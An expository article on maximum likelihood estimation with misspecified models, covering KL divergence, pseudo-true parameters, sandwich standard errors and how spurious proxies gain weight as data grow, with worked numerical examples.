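# Maximum likelihood with a wrong model: fitting the accidents of a dataset and relying on spurious correlations

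## Likelihood, wrong models and two kinds of error

Maximum likelihood estimation fits a statistical model to data by choosing values for the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, that make the observed data most probable. Ronald Fisher gave the method its modern form between 1912 and 1922. Ordinary least squares and the standard training of neural networks to classify images or predict the next word of a text are both instances of it.

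The best-known guarantees of maximum likelihood assume that some setting of the parameters describes the process that generated the data, which is usually false. The method still returns an estimate, but the estimate then depends on which data happened to be collected. Variables with no bearing on the outcome can also enter the fit because they correlate with something the model leaves out. Such a fit may predict well on data like those it came from but badly once circumstances change.

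### From a coin to the Kullback-Leibler divergence

If a coin with probability p of landing heads is tossed ten times and lands heads seven times, that particular sequence of tosses has probability p⁷(1 − p)³. The likelihood is this expression treated as a function of p, with the tosses held fixed. It is about 0.00098 at p = 0.5 and reaches its maximum of about 0.0022 at p = 0.7, the observed share of heads. The likelihood only ranks the possible values of p by how well each accounts for the tosses; it does not give the probability that the coin has a particular bias.

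Products of many small probabilities are awkward to handle, so statisticians take logarithms and change the sign. The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. It is zero if that probability is one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the average log loss, which for the ten tosses is 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.611 at p = 0.7 (in natural logarithms). In his lecture notes *Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nowak (2009) shows that minimising log loss means minimising squared errors when the noise around a curve is Gaussian, and absolute errors when it follows the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails.

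Now suppose that the coin is in fact fair. In the long run a forecaster who uses p = 0.7 will average a log loss of 0.780 per toss, while one who uses p = 0.5 will average 0.693. The difference, 0.087, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the expected extra log loss from using the model instead of the true distribution. For a true distribution q and a model p,

KL(q ‖ p) = E[log q(Y) − log p(Y)], with Y drawn from q.

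The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, so the order of the arguments matters. Here the average is over the true distribution.

A three-line derivation connects the likelihood to this quantity. Let p(y; θ) be the probability that the model gives to y when its parameters are θ.

1. Maximum likelihood picks the θ that minimises the average log loss on the sample, (1/n) Σ −log p(yᵢ; θ).
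2. As the sample grows, the law of large numbers brings that average to the expected log loss, E[−log p(Y; θ)].
3. The expected log loss equals E[−log q(Y)] + KL(q ‖ p(·; θ)), and the first term does not contain θ.

Maximum likelihood therefore minimises, up to a constant, an estimate of the KL divergence from the true distribution. Nowak assumes the true distribution is in the family, so the smallest attainable divergence is zero, but the three-line derivation does not need that assumption. If the true distribution is outside the family, the smallest divergence is above zero, and under standard conditions the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the parameter that attains it, which statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter.

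In regression and classification, the model gives a distribution of the outcome y for each input x. The average is also taken over the inputs, so errors count more at common inputs and not at all at inputs that never occur. This weighting does little harm when the model is right, because one setting of the parameters is then best at every input. When the model is wrong, the best setting may differ from input to input, so the fitted parameters depend partly on which inputs are common.

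### When no parameter is right

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), defines a statistical model as a family of probability distributions. The model is well-specified if the family contains the true distribution and misspecified if it does not. For example, a model of independent tosses with a fixed chance of heads is well-specified for an ordinary coin but misspecified if the person tossing swaps coins halfway through. Shalizi adds that we should very rarely think a model is well-specified.

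*Misspecification in Statistical Models* describes a proposal by Bruce Lindsay and Liawei Liu (2009) to measure how wrong a model is by the number of observations needed to detect that it is false. The probability of failing to detect this falls exponentially as the sample grows, at a rate set by a KL divergence. A model that is only slightly wrong can therefore pass every test on a dataset of moderate size. Passing is also only weak evidence that the model will fit data from a distribution other than the one that produced the dataset.

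The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt discusses that gap in his post *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. He is interested in inferring things that no dataset records directly, such as what a person values. He notes that if the model is well-specified, maximising predictive accuracy recovers the true parameter as the data grow, under some technical conditions. A misspecified model has no true parameter to recover. One could define the best-predicting parameter as the correct one, but it may predict poorly in very different settings and may mislead anyone who wants to know about causes.

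His illustration is a straight line fitted to a curve. If the true curve is y = x² and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the least-squares line has slope 1. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 instead, the slope is −1. Analysts with these two datasets would disagree about whether y rises or falls with x, and a million more observations from the same ranges would not change either one's conclusion.

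Steinhardt calls this misspecification error and distinguishes it from overfitting, which occurs when there is too little data for the complexity of the model and noise drives the estimate. The coin estimate of 0.7 is a small example of overfitting. It fit the ten tosses better than the true value of 0.5 did, with an average log loss of 0.611 against 0.693, but it will predict future tosses worse. The model family contains the fair coin, so a few thousand more tosses would bring the estimate close to 0.5. Misspecification error can remain even with unlimited data, because the best-fitting parameters differ from one situation to another.

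Overfitting is the error that would shrink towards zero with more data from the same source. It comes from the accidents of a single sample, such as a lucky run of heads or an irrelevant variable that happened to correlate with the outcome in forty cases. Misspecification error would remain, and it includes the error from relying on associations that hold in any amount of data from one source but fail elsewhere. A line fitted to five noisy points on a parabola has both kinds of error.

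The test is imperfect because failure in other conditions does not by itself prove that the model was wrong. One reader of the post pointed out that a well-specified model can also predict well in familiar conditions and badly in others if the data are few, and gave the example of a toy classifier that did well until somebody perturbed its inputs adversarially. The reader's conclusion that the problem is always data that are too scarce or not rich enough overlooks wrong models. Data from the whole parabola would show that the straight line is wrong, but no amount of data would make a straight line fit. Another possibility, prominent with large neural networks, is that many different predictors fit the training distribution equally well and more data from it cannot distinguish among them.

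### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, whether it arises by chance or because another variable drives both quantities. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 65 papers from the field and found four standards. Researchers call a correlation spurious when it is irrelevant to the task, when it does not generalise to unseen data, when a human would not use it, or when using it does harm. These standards can conflict. Most nurses are women, so a system that draws every nurse as a woman uses a fairly stable association, but a critic may still object to the stereotype.

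To study maximum likelihood, we more urgently need to separate three kinds of association that more data and new circumstances affect differently.

Some spurious correlations are coincidences in one sample. Steinhardt gives the example of margarine consumption, which may correlate well with the divorce rate without any causal link. A reader replied that this looks like "basic overfitting", because with enough variables to compare, some pair will match by chance, and presumably nobody expects margarine to predict future divorces. The reader is right, and the example fits poorly in an argument about misspecification. Bell and Wang give a similar example, in which the phase of the moon correlates with air quality in one sample but not in a new one.

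Other associations are real but unstable. Photographers mostly find cows on pasture and camels in deserts, so the colour of the background helps a classifier to tell the animals apart. More photographs of the same sort would only confirm that it helps, but it can mislead the classifier when a cow is standing on sand. Bell and Wang take a similar medical example from Zech and colleagues (2018). A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position helped to indicate which hospital an image came from, and therefore how common pneumonia was there.

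Unstable associations have two origins, which Steinmann and colleagues (2024) call world-induced and sampling-induced in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. The link between waterbirds and water is world-induced, because waterbirds really do appear over water more often than landbirds do. If only the waterbird pictures in a collection carry a photographer's signature, the link between signature and bird is sampling-induced, because it comes from how somebody assembled the collection. Relying on the signature is different from overfitting, even though people would ordinarily call the signature an accident of the dataset. A million more pictures gathered in the same way would carry the same signatures, and Steinmann and colleagues define their terms on the assumption that drawing from the distorted source adds no error of its own.

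Testing on held-out data from the same source as the training data will not catch such an association either. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's dependence on a spurious feature and its test loss, which implies that the dependence can improve performance as long as the test data come from the training distribution. Minimising log loss therefore does not prevent a model from relying on spurious features.

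Finally, some associations are stable but not causal. Steinhardt had remarked that some people define a causal relationship as a robust statistical correlation. In the comments, Ilya Shpitser, who researches causal inference at Johns Hopkins University, replied that this definition would be wrong. He gave the example of siblings' eye colours, which are reliably correlated because the siblings share parents, though neither causes the other. Similarly, the tides and the brightness of the night sky both depend on the moon's phase, and Bell and Wang observe that one could predict the tide fairly well from the moonlight.

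How much Steinhardt and Shpitser disagree depends on the range of situations considered. If a surgeon changed the colour of one sibling's eyes, the other's would stay the same, and the correlation would fail. Steinhardt asks that, for causal questions, the range include the intervention in question. When it includes the surgery, his criterion and Shpitser's give the same result for the siblings. But the correlation is robust if the range covers only ordinary families, and Shpitser's point then holds.

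From here on, "spurious correlation" means an association that helps prediction in the training distribution but fails under slightly different conditions. Relying on the correlation between margarine consumption and divorce rates counts as overfitting, because that correlation is an accident of the dataset. A sibling's eye colour is a good predictor of a person's own, and using it is fine as long as it isn't treated as a cause.

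### Nearby worlds

The definition must limit which worlds it covers. No predictor works under every possible distribution of data. Bell and Wang point out that requiring complete generality would make every correlation spurious, because each one fails under some distribution. They also find that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which distributions they mean.

A nearby world is a data distribution that one realistic change in circumstances would have produced. Suppose a commuter notices over a year that the bus arrives a few minutes after the neighbour's car has left. The association is real, and on most mornings it predicts the bus as well as a timetable does. Then the neighbour takes a job with a later start. The bus, the road and the commuter have not changed, but a commuter who relies on the neighbour's car will now miss the bus. The world with the neighbour's new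 job is nearby, but a world in which buses run at random is not, so the printed timetable should not be faulted for failing there.

"Realistic" leaves room for judgement, and formal measures of the distance between distributions remove only part of it. For an image classifier, photographs from another city may count as a modest change and photographs from another continent as a large one, and a correlation can hold under the first and fail under the second. Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the model's purpose. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. They also insist that even a correlation of exactly 1 can be spurious.

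Because a misspecified model has no true parameter to estimate, Steinhardt proposes judging it by how well it predicts across many such "counterfactual worlds". He concedes that it is less clear how to train a model to do this, because the counterfactual data are typically missing. Shpitser replied that he did not see how counterfactuals would solve the problem of misspecification, since a model of what would have happened can also be misspecified.

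## What the estimate converges to when no model is true

Peter Huber proved in 1967 that maximum likelihood estimates converge under conditions weak enough to include wrong models. The econometrician Halbert White worked out the consequences for estimation and testing in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). White warned that the limit, called the pseudo-true parameter, may not be the quantity the researcher wanted, even though it is well defined.

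The simplest version of the result assumes independent observations from one distribution, a log loss that varies smoothly with the parameters, and a single parameter value that minimizes the divergence. If two values tie, the estimate can be near one in one sample and near the other in the next, however large the samples are.

### The spread around the limit

In a finite sample the estimate misses its limit by a random amount. Reid (2025), in *When likelihood goes wrong*, gives the large-sample result compactly: the estimate is approximately normal around the pseudo-true parameter, with a covariance that depends on two matrices. Write ℓ(y; θ) for the log loss on one observation, θ̂ for the estimate and θ* for the pseudo-true parameter. Then

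J = E[∇²ℓ(Y; θ*)], the expected curvature of the log loss,

K = Var[∇ℓ(Y; θ*)], the variance of its gradient,

and the covariance of θ̂ is approximately J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n. Both J and K are averages over the true distribution. Statisticians call the formula the sandwich, with K as the filling. It takes three steps to derive.

1. The estimate minimises the average log loss on the sample, so the gradient of that average is zero at θ̂.
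2. Near θ*, the gradient is roughly ḡ + J(θ̂ − θ*), where ḡ is the average gradient at θ*. Setting this to zero gives θ̂ − θ* ≈ −J⁻¹ḡ.
3. The gradient at θ* has mean zero, because θ* minimises the expected log loss. An average of n independent gradients therefore has covariance K/n, and multiplying ḡ by J⁻¹ turns this into J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n.

A sharply curved loss keeps the estimate close to θ*, while gradients that differ widely between observations scatter it.

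Introductory textbooks give the simpler covariance J⁻¹/n, which is correct when J = K. A model's probabilities sum to one at every θ, and differentiating that sum twice shows that the expected curvature equals the variance of the gradient when the data come from the model. If the model is right, the data come from it at θ*, so J = K and one J⁻¹ cancels against K. If the model is wrong, J and K are averages over some other distribution, and the identity no longer guarantees that they are equal, though they may happen to be. White used the properties of the information matrix, the textbook name for the common value of J and K, to construct tests for misspecification.

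Suppose an analyst estimates a mean with a Gaussian model whose variance is fixed at 1, but the data have variance 4. The log loss is (y − μ)²/2 plus a constant, so its curvature is 1 and its gradient, μ − y, has variance 4. With 100 observations, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 0.1, while the sandwich formula gives the correct value, 0.2. The estimate still converges to the true mean, so the wrong variance in the model affects only the stated uncertainty.

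### A straight line on a parabola

A wrong model can also change the limit, as in Steinhardt's example of fitting a straight line to y = x². Suppose the data contain no noise and the model assumes Gaussian noise of constant variance. The best line is then the least-squares line, which passes through the point (mean of x, mean of y) and has a slope equal to the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x.

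If x is uniform on [0, 1], the slope is 1, as before, and the means of x and y are 1/2 and 1/3, so the best line is x − 1/6. If x is uniform on [1, 2], the means are 3/2 and 7/3, the covariance is 1/4 and the variance of x is 1/12. The best line is then 3x − 13/6, which is three times as steep.

The first line fits well on [0, 1], where its mean squared error is 1/180 and it accounts for 15/16 of the variance of y. On [1, 2] its mean squared error is 241/180, which is 241 times as large. Always guessing 7/3, the average of y on [1, 2], would give a smaller error there, 136/180. At x = 2 the line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. The line fitted on [1, 2] has a mean squared error of 1/180 on that interval and 241/180 on [0, 1].

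More data from [0, 1] only bring the estimate closer to x − 1/6. The sandwich formula gives a standard error of about 0.324/√n for the slope. With 10,000 observations, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.994 to 1.006, far from the best-fitting slope of 3 on [1, 2].

The slope has a standard error even though y contains no noise. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) explains that each sample contains different values of x, and a line fitted to one set of points on a curve differs from a line fitted to another. If the true relation were straight and free of noise, every sample would give the same line. The textbook formula treats the gap between curve and line as if it were random noise of constant size, so it gives a standard error of 0.258/√n, which is about 20 per cent too small.

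### A parameter of the inputs as well as the relation

The parabola is a case of a general theorem. Buja and colleagues show that, when the average outcome at each input is a fixed function, the coefficients of the best-fitting linear model depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if that function is nonlinear. In the nonlinear case, a regression slope therefore reflects both the relation under study and which inputs were observed.

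Standard practice hides this dependence because, as *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) points out, analysts usually treat inputs as fixed numbers even when those inputs are as random as the outcome. Buja and colleagues show that the usual justification for this holds only if some parameter value is correct. The justification is that regression models describe only the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, so the probability of the inputs cancels in the ratio of the likelihoods of any two parameter values. When no parameter value is correct, they write, "it is the regressor distribution that affects the parameters", a regressor being an input.

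Researchers who pool many studies of the same variables often find that the slopes differ from study to study, which they call parameter heterogeneity. Buja and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the model is wrong and the studies have different input distributions.

Narrow ranges make the problem harder to notice, because a straight line approximates any smooth curve well over a short stretch. On the parabola, the best line over an interval of width w has a mean squared error of w⁴/180, which is less than one millionth when w = 0.1. The best line has a slope of 0.1 on [0, 0.1] and 1.9 on [0.9, 1]. Both fits would look almost perfect, and with ordinary measurement noise, a researcher with data from only one of these intervals would have little chance of detecting the curvature.

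With one input, comparing the two ranges would at least explain the disagreement. With several inputs, studies may differ in how the inputs occur together, and separate averages for each input do not show this. Buja and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to diagnose the effect on the coefficients from such summaries. A wrong model with several inputs can also give weight to a variable that has no effect of its own.

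*Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the argument to almost any type of regression. "Nonlinearity" has no obvious meaning for some of these models, and attempts to generalise it failed, so the paper turns the theorem into a definition: a regression is misspecified if its parameter depends on the distribution of the inputs. Misspecification then depends only on whether the answer would change if the same relation were observed at other inputs, as it would for a line fitted to the parabola. The definition does not refer to a true distribution inside or outside a family. An analyst who knows where the line will be used can reweight the data towards that range, but the new line will also suit only one distribution of inputs.

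### Whether the limit is worth knowing

The argument for the pseudo-true parameter is that it remains a meaningful summary when the model is wrong. It exists for almost any distribution of the data, and it equals the ordinary parameter when the model is right. Buja and colleagues treat a slope as a property of the joint distribution, much as a mean is a property of a single variable. The pseudo-true parameter also gives the best predictions the model family can make for new cases from the same source. For example, no straight line has a smaller mean squared error on [0, 1] than x − 1/6.

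This defence requires valid standard errors, and the formula used to compute them can matter in practice. Buja and colleagues fitted a linear regression to data on homelessness in 505 census tracts of Los Angeles. They computed standard errors with the usual formula, with the sandwich formula, and by repeatedly resampling whole tracts as a check. The sandwich and resampling results agreed closely, but the usual formula often differed from both. The t-value in the table below is the slope divided by its standard error. By convention, a t-value above about 2 or below about −2 counts as evidence of an association.

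| Input | Slope | Usual standard error | Sandwich standard error | Usual t | Sandwich t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant (%) | 4.629 | 0.901 | 1.363 | 5.14 | 3.40 |
| Commercial (%) | 0.737 | 0.273 | 0.397 | 2.70 | 1.86 |
| Industrial (%) | 0.905 | 0.321 | 0.592 | 2.82 | 1.53 |
| Median income ($1,000s) | −0.183 | 0.187 | 0.108 | −0.98 | −1.70 |

The sandwich correction considerably weakens the apparent evidence on commercial and industrial land but strengthens the evidence on income. Since the correction can widen or narrow an interval, an analyst cannot allow for it by widening every interval.

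The statistician David Freedman objected to such corrections in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2006). He argued that the sandwich is unlikely to help much when the model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may give the right standard error for an estimate of the wrong quantity. For example, the interval from 0.994 to 1.006 is accurate for the slope of the best line on [0, 1], but it can't be used to find how steeply y rises at x = 2, where the true slope is 4.

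The political scientists King and Roberts (2014) go further. They argue that if the sandwich standard error differs much from the usual one, the model is wrong somewhere and the estimates themselves are probably biased, so the researcher should revise the model. On that view, the Los Angeles table gives reason to distrust its first column of numbers as well as its second.

A large discrepancy shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that the estimate has missed its target. In the example with a fixed Gaussian variance, the sandwich doubled the standard error, but the estimate still converged to the true mean. Whether the estimate misses depends on which part of the model is false. *Advantages of the robust variance estimator*, from the documentation of the statistics package Stata, draws this distinction for logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.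 Choosing a slightly wrong curve to turn a linear score into a probability is almost always harmless. But if the analyst leaves out a squared term that the score should contain, nobody can say what the fitted coefficient means, whatever its standard error.

Some models have a structure that lets the estimate of the quantity of interest converge to the true value even when the model is wrong. Reid gives an example with pairs of survival times, as in a study that treats one member of each pair. The times in pair i follow exponential distributions with rates γᵢ/ψ and γᵢψ, where γᵢ is particular to the pair and ψ, which is common to all pairs, measures the treatment's effect. To avoid estimating a separate γᵢ for every pair, the statistician assumes that the γᵢ come from a gamma distribution. The estimate of ψ converges to the true value whatever distribution the γᵢ really have.

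Heather Battey and Reid trace this to the opposite ways in which ψ enters the two rates. Because of that symmetry, the expected mixed second derivative of the log likelihood with respect to ψ and the parameters of the gamma distribution is zero under the true distribution. Wrong assumptions about the γᵢ then do not shift the estimate of ψ. Checking the condition directly would require knowing the true distribution, but the structure of the pairs guarantees it. Reid cautions that these results establish only what the estimate converges to, and that its variance is much harder to work out. White's book *Estimation, Inference and Specification Analysis* (1994) also gives conditions for recovering a parameter of interest from a misspecified model.

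So Freedman's objection is strongest where no such protection exists and the user cares about something other than prediction under the original distribution. The obvious response is to improve the model. In *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017), Andrew Gelman says the dispute seems pointless to him because he would model unequal variances and clusters of related observations directly, where they matter to his question. This approach works for the parabola, since adding x² to the line makes the model correct.

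With real data, the analyst doesn't know which term is missing. Buja and colleagues agree that analysts should check their models, but point out that the usual inferences are no longer valid once an analyst has used the data to choose the model. They also cite a 1996 result by Enno Mammen that in a regression with many inputs, the residuals tend to look the way the model assumes, whatever the true errors look like. Diagnostic plots may therefore show no problem even when the model is wrong.

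### When a decision needs the true value

Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when someone who needs the true value can safely use the pseudo-true value instead. The true value here is a quantity that exists whether or not the model holds, such as the average effect of a treatment. Their decision-maker is a Bayesian, who starts with a prior distribution over what might be true and updates it with the data. The main analysis assumes that the decision-maker already knows the distribution of the data exactly, so any remaining uncertainty is due to misspecification.

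The setting is linear minimum distance, a relative of maximum likelihood. The model implies k linear equations in p unknown parameters, with k larger than p, and the pseudo-true value minimises a weighted sum of squared violations of these equations. Suppose a model implies that three comparisons measure the same effect, but with unlimited data they give 1, 2 and 3. The model must be wrong. If the comparisons have equal weight, the pseudo-true effect is 2.

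Whether 2 is a good guide to the true effect depends on what the decision-maker believes about the violations. Andrews and colleagues assume that the weighted sum of squares and the weights together contain all the information in the data about the true value. They also assume that, under the prior, the violations average zero and are unrelated to the coefficients in the equations. Under a few technical conditions, these assumptions imply that violations of equal weighted size are equally likely in every direction.

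Even a decision-maker with such a prior usually remains uncertain about the true value. Beliefs concentrate on the pseudo-true value only if the prior makes the expected violation vanishingly small and large violations extremely improbable. Andrews and colleagues find negligible misspecification hard to justify in many economic applications. The concentration also disappears whenever the equations conflict if the decision-maker gives any weight, however small, to a fixed prior that allows violations of all sizes. The data then overwhelmingly favour this broader prior, because the observed conflict was almost impossible under the narrow one. Giving the prior heavier tails can have a similar effect.

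They therefore propose a confidence interval for the true value. For one parameter, or one combination of parameters, it is

pseudo-true value ± t · σ · √(D/(k − p)).

D is the smallest possible weighted sum of squared violations. σ is small when changing the parameter would change the violations a great deal, and t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with k − p degrees of freedom. In the three-comparison example, D is 2, k − p is 2, σ is 1/√3 and t is 4.30 for 95 per cent coverage, so the interval is 2 ± 2.48.

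This is the same as the textbook interval for the mean of three measurements of 1, 2 and 3. The calculation treats the equations as observations and uses the disagreement among them to measure error. More data for each comparison would not narrow the interval, because the example already assumes unlimited data.

An alternative is to set an upper bound on the total violation and report every parameter value compatible with it. Andrews and colleagues show that this range shrinks as the equations conflict more, because the visible conflict accounts for more of the permitted violation and leaves less room for error in the parameter. Their own interval widens as the conflict grows, which seems more sensible. Its 95 per cent coverage is an average over the prior, calculated before seeing the data, and does not hold separately for each possible truth.

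The parabola shows how much depends on treating all directions alike. One of the paper's examples predicts outcomes at unobserved inputs. Similarly, suppose we fit a straight line to the exact values of x² at eleven evenly spaced, equally weighted points from 0 to 1, then use it to predict the value at x = 2. The line gives 1.85, and the proposed 95 per cent interval runs from 1.53 to 2.17, but the true value is 4.

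This does not contradict the theorem, because a prior that treats all directions alike assigns very little probability to such a case. A line follows the parabola closely between 0 and 1, so the visible misfit is small, and the formula therefore gives a modest estimate of the error at x = 2. But the parabola keeps bending away from the line, so the actual error outside the observed range is large.

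## How a wrong model makes an irrelevant variable useful

A straight line cannot follow the bend of a parabola, so it leaves part of the outcome unexplained. If another variable is correlated with the unexplained part, maximum likelihood gives it a nonzero coefficient, whether or not it affects the outcome. A variable that has no effect of its own but correlates with something the model omits is called a proxy. Its coefficient is part of the pseudo-true parameter, so more data will not remove it, and the proxy improves predictions for as long as the correlation lasts.

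### A proxy for a missing curve

Suppose X is a day's temperature, rescaled to follow a standard normal distribution, and Y is a town's electricity use:

Y = X + b(X² − 1) + noise, with noise of variance 1.

The squared term raises electricity use on unusually hot or cold days. The dataset also contains S, the amount of space the local newspaper gives to the weather, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Editors give more space to extreme weather, so S has correlation ρ with X² − 1. They treat heat and cold alike, so S is uncorrelated with X. Newspaper coverage has no effect on electricity use.

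An analyst who does not suspect that the relationship is curved fits a model that is linear in X and S. Three steps give the coefficient that S would have with unlimited data.

1. S and X are uncorrelated, so the coefficient of S is the covariance of S and Y divided by the variance of S.
2. Of the three terms in Y, only b(X² − 1) is correlated with S. Since X² − 1 has variance 2, the covariance is √2·ρ·b.
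3. The variance of S is 1, so the coefficient is √2·ρ·b.

With b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the coefficient of S is 0.57 and the coefficient of X is 1. A naive reader would conclude that newspaper coverage matters more than half as much as the temperature. If the analyst adds X² to the model, the coefficient of S becomes zero, because X and X² account for everything in Y except noise that is unrelated to S.

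The linear model without S has a mean squared error of 1.50, of which 1 is noise that no model could predict. Including S reduces the remaining error from 2b² = 0.50 to 2b²(1 − ρ²) = 0.18.

Now suppose a new editor changes the weather coverage, and the correlation between S and X² − 1 becomes ρ′. The temperatures, the town's response to them and the variance of S stay the same, and the analyst keeps the old coefficients. The error beyond noise is the variance of b(X² − 1) − √2·ρ·b·S, which works out as

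2b²(1 + ρ² − 2ρρ′).

| New correlation ρ′ | Error beyond noise with S | Error beyond noise without S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 1.46 | 0.50 |

When ρ is positive, including S helps only if ρ′ exceeds ρ/2, so the proxy does harm if its correlation falls by more than half, even if the sign stays the same. If the correlation vanishes, including S makes predictions worse by 0.32, the same amount by which it used to improve them. A reversal to −0.8 is worse, but it would require a newspaper that writes about the weather mainly when the weather is unremarkable. An editor losing interest in the weather is a much more ordinary change, so the third row seems the more relevant warning.

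### Why the evidence for the proxy keeps growing

Adding useless parameters to a model raises the maximised likelihood, because each one can fit a little noise. Samuel Wilks worked out the size of this effect in 1938. In a well-specified model, twice the gain in log-likelihood from one useless parameter approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a mean of 1. The average gain is therefore about half a nat (the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural), whether there are a hundred observations or a million.

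This is why complexity penalties work so well against useless parameters in a well-specified model. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the logarithm of the sample size from the log-likelihood for each parameter, or about 3.5 nats at n = 1,000, and a useless parameter rarely raises the log-likelihood that much.

A proxy in a wrong model gains far more. Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova (2026), in *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, use a standard formula for the gain from adding a variable to a Gaussian regression:

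gain = (n/2) · log(1/(1 − r²)).

Here r is the partial correlation between the new variable and the outcome, which is their correlation after removing what the other inputs explain linearly. In the electricity example r² is 0.32/1.50, so S gains about 0.12 nats per observation. At n = 1,000 the gain is 120 nats, and the BIC penalty is 3.5. The expected gain exceeds the penalty from roughly ten observations, and the gap then widens without limit because the gain grows in proportion to n and the penalty in proportion to log n.

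Ghosh and colleagues point out that the smallest partial correlation that can overcome the penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n) as the number of observations, n, grows. In the electricity example with 1,000 observations, BIC favours including S if the correlation between S and X² − 1 exceeds about 0.14. With a million observations, a correlation of 0.0065 is enough.

As the data grow, the coefficient of S settles at √2·ρ·b, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.0065 still gets a tiny coefficient and can do almost no harm. But more data remove any statistical reason to doubt the strong proxies. The gain from S grows linearly only if the model omits something and S is correlated with what it omits. If ρ were zero, the gain would stay bounded even though the model still lacked the curve.

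A model can also omit a whole variable. Ghosh and colleagues simulated networks of five variables in which an unrecorded cause influenced two variables that had no direct link. They then applied a Bayesian method that scores every possible causal network, assuming that no such hidden cause exists. When the simulation had no hidden cause, the method gave an arrow between the two variables an average probability of 0.02 to 0.08, depending on the network's structure. When the hidden cause was present and each dataset had 5,000 observations, the average rose to between 0.61 and 0.89. In some structures, the method gave the false arrow about as high a probability as the true ones.

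Methods that shrink coefficients to prevent overfitting do not solve the problem either. In *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) simulated an outcome that depended on five of ten inputs, through a linear part and the product of three of them. They fitted linear models, which omit the product. To create a proxy, they were more likely to keep observations in which one of the five inputs that did not affect the outcome was close to the outcome's predictable part.

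Ordinary least squares gave the inert inputs coefficients whose absolute values added up to 0.331 on average with 1,000 observations and 0.338 with 4,000. These coefficients should all have been zero, and quadrupling the data did not bring them closer to zero. Lasso and ridge regression, which penalise large coefficients, did slightly worse, at 0.333 and 0.334 with 1,000 observations. Kuang and colleagues suggest that lasso worsens the original omission by dropping some of the inputs that matter. A stronger training correlation also led to larger coefficients on the inert inputs, which is consistent with the formula √2·ρ·b.

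They compared these fits with their own method, which reweights the data to make the inputs uncorrelated. Least squares predicted better when the correlation in the test data was similar to the one in training, and much worse when it was strongly reversed. In a test on air pollution in ten American states, standard regression trained on one state likewise did better in states with similar weather, while the reweighted version did better where the weather differed more. This evidence is weaker because nobody knows which of the weather variables, if any, are irrelevant.

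### Cold drinks and an unrecorded temperature

Steinhardt describes the same problem in data on consumers' drink purchases. A researcher infers the utility that each consumer attaches to each drink from the purchases and factors such as price. People like cold drinks more on warm days, but nobody recorded the temperature.

He lists three possible effects. If a recorded variable happens to correlate with the temperature, the researcher may conclude that it predicts a preference for cold drinks. The fitted model may instead have greater uncertainty about utility to account for the unexplained variation. Or the estimated utilities of the drinks may be closer together, so that random factors more easily change the choice.

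To see how these effects arise, suppose half the days are warm, and 90 per cent of a shop's customers choose a cold drink over a hot one on warm days and 10 per cent on cool days. Over the year, half of the drinks sold are cold. A model fitted only to these choices will estimate that the two kinds of drink have equal utility, so the customers look indifferent, although on any day nine in ten of them want the same kind of drink.

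Suppose the data also record whether the shop's awning was out, as it was on 90 per cent of warm days and 10 per cent of cool ones. Cold drinks make up 82 per cent of sales when the awning is out and 18 per cent when it is not. A logistic regression gives the awning a coefficient of 3.0. If the data had also included the temperature, its coefficient would have been 4.4 and the awning's would have been zero.

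Steinhardt expects a mixture of the three effects in practice. The electricity example also has a mixture, since S accounts for part of the missing curve and the rest raises the fitted noise variance from 1 to 1.18.

The awning is a good input for forecasting sales at this shop. Relying on it becomes a problem when the owner asks what customers want, or puts the awning out in January to sell more cold drinks. Steinhardt's more serious example is the design of timber auctions, where the designer needs to know what bidders value to predict how they would bid under different rules.

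### Clusters that multiply with the data

A mixture model treats each observation as coming from one of several groups, each with its own distribution, usually a Gaussian. Biologists use such models to count cell types from measurements of gene activity. If the real groups are not exactly Gaussian, an extra component can improve the fit by correcting the shape of a group the model already has. Like the newspaper coverage, the extra component then makes up for something the model lacks.

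Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that the inferred number of components can keep growing without limit as the data grow. They study a Bayesian analysis with a prior over every possible number of components. If the true distribution is not a finite mixture of components with the assumed shape, but such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily closely, the posterior probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as the data grow. The theorem needs some regularity conditions, which Gaussian components satisfy. If the prior sets a maximum number of components, the posterior typically concentrates on that maximum.

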